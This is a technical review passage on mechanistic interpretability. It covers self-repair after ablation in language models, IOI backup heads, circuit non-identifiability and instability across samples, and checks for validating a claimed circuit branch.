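The experiments tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, all released in 2024, on 478 to 598 pairs of statements per model. Fully swapping the core removed 53% to 57% of the margin.

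The later units were mostly MLP neurons, along with some directions in attention head outputs. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* selected them from the weights, choosing those that raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong". The core could reach 81 of them. Of these, 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays.

"Followed the law" means only that the slope was reliably different from zero. The test did not check whether the line was straight. Of the other 13 units, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold, so their role is unresolved.

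As a separate check of the shape, the experimenters fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the units at +0.5 and −0.5. The table gives the R² of the lines' predictions at those two doses, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average.

| Model | R² at the held-out doses |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 |

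These figures depend on giving each unit separate constants for true and false statements. With one constant for both, Mistral's R² falls to −0.41.

The held-out doses also lie between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would do fairly well. A quadratic through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, once each error was scaled by the measurement's uncertainty. The true responses are therefore slightly curved, although fitting the quadratic barely changed the slopes. Beyond a dose of −1, most units level off and the line no longer applies.

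The ratio of 52 to 16 describes only units with recognisable vocabulary, and selecting different units could change it. The main experiments cover one task at one token position and use only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly.

Some evidence suggests that the slopes reflect the trained network and not just the procedure. In all four models, units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output direction tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. However, the alignment doesn't indicate the slope's sign, and it predicts a unit's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope's steepness.

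### The IOI heads

The IOI experiment used 300 pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged and took name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten of the heads examined are in layers 10 and 11, where the core can affect them. The test was stricter here because it also rejected heads whose response was more curved than straight.

| Head | Group in the 2022 circuit | Slope | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
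| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Not in the circuit | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 | No |

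All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights. Four of them are among the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues listed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* also labels head 11.6 a backup, but it isn't on that list.

Head 10.7, a negative name mover, has by far the steepest slope. This supports the suspicion that much of the compensation Gong and colleagues measured outside the documented backups comes from negative name movers opposing the answer less.

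Heads 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded to the core. Wang and colleagues selected the backups by their effect after the name movers were removed, but did not require that effect to have grown. These two heads may therefore have kept contributing what they did before the removal.

Head 11.10 had a curved response, apparently because it receives much of the core's influence through 10.7. When the experimenters included 10.7 in the core, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight, and the R² of its fit rose from 0.41 to 0.97. The explanation is sensible, but they looked for it only after the head had failed the test.

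The count of seven also depends on the procedure. These figures used a replacement activation from an unmodified run of the partner prompt. With the nested intervention from the true/false task, all ten heads passed, but the predictions at held-out doses were less accurate.

### What a constant can't do

The most striking results in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* come from units that oppose the correct verdict in the intact model and support it after the core changes. Qwen's neuron 13033 goes from about −2.9 to more than +4, but only at doses of −3 and below, where the experimenter has inserted an exaggerated signal for the wrong verdict. The neuron still opposes the core, which now favours the wrong verdict, so its opposition helps the correct one.

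An ordinary ablation can't produce this reversal, at least if the responses are linear. The nested intervention gives both prompts the same dose, whereas zero ablation sets the core to zero in both, which gave doses of −2 and +2 in the earlier example. An appendix shows that E depends on the average of the two doses, which is 0 when any constant replaces the core. A unit's contribution then equals its constant term, own, whatever the value of v. For Qwen's neuron, own is −1.79.

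This weakens the comparison between counterweights and backups. According to the fitted lines, only eight of the 52 counterweights would switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it when the core's signal disappears. All eight are in Llama, with contributions below 0.01. The larger counterweights would mostly still oppose the verdict, but less strongly. By contrast, the documented IOI backups together already add to the margin in the intact model and add more after the ablation.

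### Growth from LayerNorm

Some apparent repair comes from layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which scales up whatever remains when an ablation shrinks the residual stream. If the stream shrinks from 10 to 8, a contribution of 0.4 becomes 0.5 and one of −0.4 becomes −0.5. Rescaling therefore makes a negative contribution look stronger but can't make it positive.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* measured the final rescaling in three of the four models and found multipliers from 0.89 to 1.16. For the strongest or most prominent counterweight in each model, rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change in contribution, and at most 0.6% at a dose of −1. In half the cases, it would have pushed the contribution in the wrong direction.

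These results don't carry over to ordinary ablations. A swap replaces one signal with another of similar or larger size, so the stream probably shrinks little, if at all, whereas a deletion only removes a signal. When Gong and colleagues fixed the scaling in their zero-ablation experiment, the IOI backups grew about a fifth less. Rescaling accounts for some of the apparent repair after a deletion, but most of the backups' growth needs another explanation, whether they were dormant or already responding to the name movers.

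### Dormant branch or standing opposition

On one reading of self-repair, a backup component does little or nothing while the primary set works, and damage recruits it. On a second reading, the component responds to the primary set all the time, and damage releases it. Gong and colleagues' proof concerns a dormant backup, as in the first reading, while *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues for the second.

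Much of the evidence fits both the view that ablation reveals a dependence and the view that it creates one. CoAx compares only two states, so it can't show whether the change between them was gradual or sudden. But the backups responded gradually when Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers, and the IOI heads that follow the dose law also changed gradually. For these heads, a standing connection is the better explanation.

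The two methods don't always identify the same components. When Qwen's neuron goes from −2.95 to −1.79, its effect shrinks, so CoAx, which ignores the direction of an effect, would probably give it a negative score even though the change raises the margin. A counterweight of this kind explains why a behaviour survives an ablation, but it isn't a second branch that can produce the behaviour.

The difference also matters when drawing the circuit. Leaving out a dormant backup harms only completeness. A standing counterweight already affects the margin, so leaving it out makes the circuit score too high when run alone, as the IOI circuit did when Miller and colleagues ablated edges.

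A linear response alone does not show that a component had a standing opposition to release. In Gong and colleagues' construction, the backup B contributes nothing while the primary signal q is 1, so it has no opposition to release. Yet if an experimenter gradually lowered q, ablating B would do damage of (1 − q) × w, which rises linearly from zero.

A better experiment would weaken the primary set in small steps, starting close to the intact model, and ablate the candidate at each step with LayerNorm's scaling held fixed. Selecting candidates by how much their effect grows, as CoAx does, would allow the experiment to include units without recognisable vocabulary.

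| Effect of the candidate as the primary signal weakens | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Near zero at first, then rises past some point | A dormant branch that damage recruits |
| Nonzero from the start and changes steadily | A standing response that damage releases |
| Zero at the start and rises steadily | A connection already in place, but no contribution until the signal weakens |

The results would have to be plotted for each prompt, because the existing lines run through averages over hundreds of pairs. If a backup component turned on suddenly on every prompt, but the dose that triggered it varied evenly from prompt to prompt, its average contribution would still rise in a straight line. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* acknowledges that it can't rule out components that become active only after an ablation.

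## Can the measurements single out one branching graph?

If either of two edges is enough to carry a signal, a search for the smallest faithful circuit can keep either one. This is a problem of identifiability, meaning that several graphs fit equally well no matter how much data the researcher collects. Instability is a separate problem, in which one method returns different graphs from different samples. For example, when an edge's average effect is close to the cut-off for inclusion, the search can include it with one sample of prompts and omit it with the next. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem because a larger sample reduces only instability.

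### Counting circuits in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many circuits can explain a single network. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 got every answer right.

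Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The average circuit had about 536 consistent readings, for a total of 45,543. They also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could carry out its steps. To count as a perfect match, the neurons had to respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

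The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A language model is far larger than these toy networks, which suggests more explanations, but it also performs far more tasks, which suggests fewer, and these results can't show which effect is stronger.

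A larger network, which distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The whole network must have at least that many if its earlier layers contain at least one.

The counts are high partly because the standards are permissive. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one edge, and a circuit only has to reproduce the right outputs. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

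### Four counterfactual scores

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in the 2026 series "Which Circuit is it?", examines whether stricter tests can leave fewer candidate subcircuits. It also uses a toy network, in which subcircuits #34 and #44 had matched the full network's behaviour equally well. The post treats a subcircuit as one unit and everything else in the network as its environment. Moving either part between a clean run and a corrupted run gives four scores.

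| Score | Starting run | What the experimenter inserts | High score if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Corrupted | Clean subcircuit | The clean output returns |
| Necessity | Clean | Corrupted subcircuit | The clean output disappears |
| Completeness | Corrupted | Clean environment | The clean output doesn't return |
| Independence | Clean | Corrupted environment | The clean output remains |

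Completeness here is a single test, whereas Wang and colleagues' criterion of the same name compares the circuit with the model after every possible removal.

Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, so those two scores couldn't distinguish them. Subcircuit #34 alone had the highest completeness score, and it also had the highest independence score. The candidates therefore differed in the effect of the part that each one left out.

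The sufficiency and independence tests both combine a clean subcircuit with a corrupted environment, but they can give different results if the experimenter fixes only the inserted part and lets the rest recompute. In the sufficiency test, the inserted part is the subcircuit, so it keeps its clean values whatever happens around it. In the independence test, the inserted part is the environment, so corrupted values can flow from it into the subcircuit and change the subcircuit's values.

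The post first compared sets of nodes, using only the version of each subcircuit with the most edges. It then compared the leading versions of #34 that had the same nodes but different edges, and all of them tied. The tie is expected because the interventions overwrite whole nodes, so versions with the same nodes have the same activations overwritten. Choosing the smaller version would not always break the tie, because in some pairs neither version contained the other.

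The post suggests that activation-based methods may have reached their limit, and the planned next step is to look at the weights instead. That seems premature, because path patching also works on activations and can target a single edge. It could separate two versions of the graph if only one of them includes an edge that matters. It still could not distinguish between two interchangeable edges unless the experimenter removed both.

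### Alternative circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can list every subset of a small group of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this for two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. To answer, a model has to get from the tower to France and from France to Paris.

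For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model is asked only for the first step. In most cases the model then preferred the intermediate answer, "France", to the final one, "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and looked for pairs of subsets that shared no neurons but each changed the answer.

| Model | Questions changed by all 12 neurons | Of these, questions with two separate subsets that work | Neurons in the smallest subset that works |
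|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 | 1 to 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 1 to 7 |

These alternatives aren't necessarily separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects were close to additive, and additive effects can produce many sufficient subsets once the researcher sets a threshold. If the margin is 1 and each neuron lowers it by 0.6, any two neurons will change the answer. This would also explain why separate subsets were more common when the margin was small. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation.

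Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task in which the model must continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They built the sequences from words in four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control that sampled words by their natural frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

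The circuits differed between bands, and those for rarer words were larger. But the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits also helped on words from the other bands. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ because the search picks from a set of interchangeable subgraphs, not because rare and common words have separate mechanisms.

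Tests that find no difference may just be weak, so they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations showed that the rules relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed an advantage of less than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the model. The results also depend on ablating edges. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of each source node in a circuit, instead of only the edges ACDC had selected, accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points, which hid how the circuits differed.

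*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite result. It varies seven choices in the analysis instead of the words in the prompts, and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes a search that penalises overlap to find several different circuits for one task. Different graphs are therefore easy to produce, and comparing their edges can't show whether they describe different computations. Running each circuit on the prompts used to find the other is more informative.

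### How much do circuits change between samples?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied stability in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement. They found circuits with EAP and several variants, including EAP-IG, and changed four parts of the procedure:

- They drew 100 new samples from the same prompts with replacement, a procedure called bootstrap resampling.
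- They generated new datasets for the same task, or paraphrased the prompts.
- They corrupted the prompts by adding random noise of different strengths to the token vectors.
- They changed the method of estimating edge scores, the way of combining scores across prompts, and the ablation value.

They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two ten-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of 5/15, or 0.33. They also measured each circuit's error, the fraction of prompts on which its answer differs from the full model's. The table gives the average overlap and error for EAP-IG circuits.

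| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Error, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
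| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The errors make some of the low overlaps less surprising. Under bootstrap resampling, the Llama circuits for IOI disagree with the model on about two thirds of the prompts, so their low overlap is better evidence that the search failed than that Llama has many good circuits for IOI. The greater-than circuits are more worrying, since they reproduce about four fifths of the model's answers but still share few edges.

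It is also strange that resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than generating new datasets did, because new prompts should cause at least as much variation, other things being equal. The Llama error on IOI falls from 0.66 to 0.15 between the two procedures, so they probably differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard trace the instability to the effects of individual edges, which vary from prompt to prompt. When they ablated each edge exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of its effect was often about half the mean. With the EAP approximation, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over enough prompts can still give a reliable estimate. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. Edges well above the cut-off should then appear in nearly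 every sample, and edges near it in only some.

Changing the search method can change the circuit even more than changing the prompts. On the greater-than task, two EAP-IG searches on Llama Instruct used different ablation values and different ways of combining scores. The resulting circuits had almost the same error, 0.19 and 0.20, but one had 28 edges and the other had 10. They shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086.

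Still, only 464 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges appeared in any of 330 greater-than circuits found with many combinations of settings. The most common edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, was in 91.5% of the circuits, and 94 edges were in at least 30%. The circuits look more like variations on a fairly stable core of edges than like a new mechanism each time.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard acknowledge that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, because some of it may come from small samples or approximation error. They recommend reporting the average overlap and the variation in error over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, and seven of the eight bootstrap results in the table fall below that. They also recommend justifying the settings, testing alternatives, and varying the strength of the corruption.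 In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise strength of about 0.2.

### Hypothesis tests and benchmarks

Earlier work tested circuits one at a time. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied formal tests to six circuits from the literature. The strict tests check whether the circuit does as well as the full model, whether the model's output without the circuit is unrelated to its normal output, and whether every edge in the circuit matters. The weaker tests check only whether the circuit does better than random circuits and whether removing it does more damage than removing them. Circuits that researchers had built into a model came close to the ideal, while circuits found in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. These tests take the circuit as given, so a circuit could pass them all even if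 another sample of prompts would have produced a different one.

The 2025 benchmark *MIB* compares search methods instead of individual circuits. It summarises faithfulness in two ways, one that rewards high performance and one that penalises any departure from the full model. For a model with a known circuit, it also measures how well a method recovers that circuit's edges. A version of EAP-IG performed best on average in its 2025 results, with other attribution methods close behind. A later entry in a shared task based on the benchmark used bootstrap resampling to choose more reliable edges.

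A method that does well on average can still find a poor circuit for a particular task. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that on the copying task, in models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. EAP-IG scores each edge separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so the pieces of a path it keeps may not connect.

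### Can a search learn from relations between edges?

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, give a mathematical reason to look at edges together. Suppose two edges feed the same component, whose normal input is u. Ablating one edge changes the input by a, and ablating the other changes it by b. If L is the task score as a function of the input, the interaction between the two ablations is

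L(u + a + b) − L(u + a) − L(u + b) + L(u) ≈ aᵀQb

where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of L at u, and the approximation holds for small changes. If L is linear, Q is zero and the two effects simply add. If u is a single number and L(u) = u², Q is 2 and the interaction is exactly 2ab. One score per edge can't represent this term, because it depends on both edges.

Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network, a model that passes information between connected parts of a graph, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. Training requires models whose circuits researchers already know, so they used small transformers trained to carry out the same computations as short programs. They used 25 cases for training and choosing settings, and 16 for the final test. The table gives the median AUC on the final test, this time for ranking edges instead of heads.

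| Method | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Graph neural network | 0.946 |
| Same network without information passing between edges | 0.926 |
| PGExplainer, adapted from a tool for explaining graph networks | 0.950 |

Modelling relations between edges therefore seems to help only a little. The 0.020 difference is small compared with the spread between cases, since the middle half of the full network's scores ran from 0.841 to 0.980. PGExplainer did slightly better by scoring each edge from its own features, then adjusting the scoring rule until the model with the selected edges kept its original output. Unlike the graph network, it has to repeat this adjustment for every new case.

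Tan and colleagues don't claim that interactions fully explain the gain. Their test models also have no layer normalisation, and it isn't clear whether the method would work on a model such as GPT-2. Researchers have no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for an ordinary trained transformer, so they would have to judge the method there by measures such as faithfulness.

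### Checks for a claimed branch

A researcher who claims that a branch carries a behaviour should first fix the branch and then test it on prompts that were not used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier evidence that an explanation can look faithful on the data used to find it but fail on other data. The new prompts should include other wordings and, if the claim is general, other templates. For instance, Yavuz's groups of neurons still worked on rephrased questions but had much weaker effects on different questions. That result is consistent with a claim limited to the original question, but not with a claim about two-step reasoning.

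The branch also needs to be compared with random sets of the same size from the same layers. In Yavuz's experiment, 12 random neurons never changed an answer, but each question had only one random set, and several would show the range better. Sets matched for the damage they cause, like those Gong and colleagues used for their primary set, are a harder test because most random sets do little damage. Another task's circuit is also a useful control, since *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that removing one can be just as harmful as removing the task's own circuit.

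Researchers should repeat the whole search on each resample and count how often the complete branch appears, because the frequencies of its individual edges don't determine this. If a branch has three edges and each appears in 80% of the samples, all three could appear together in anywhere from 40% to 80% of them. Researchers can also keep only the edges that appear in most runs, as Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest, but they need to check that those edges still form an unbroken path.

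A second ablation value can show that a branch affects the output without carrying information about the specific input. In another experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' effects were additive and carried over to new questions. But replacing their activations with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on these neurons for a roughly constant value, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

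The remaining check is to ablate the branch and its most plausible alternative, both separately and together. If the results match an OR gate, a graph that shows only one of the two branches is incomplete. Resampling can miss the omitted branch because a search that always tests edges in the same order may keep the same one of two interchangeable branches every time, which would make its results look stable.
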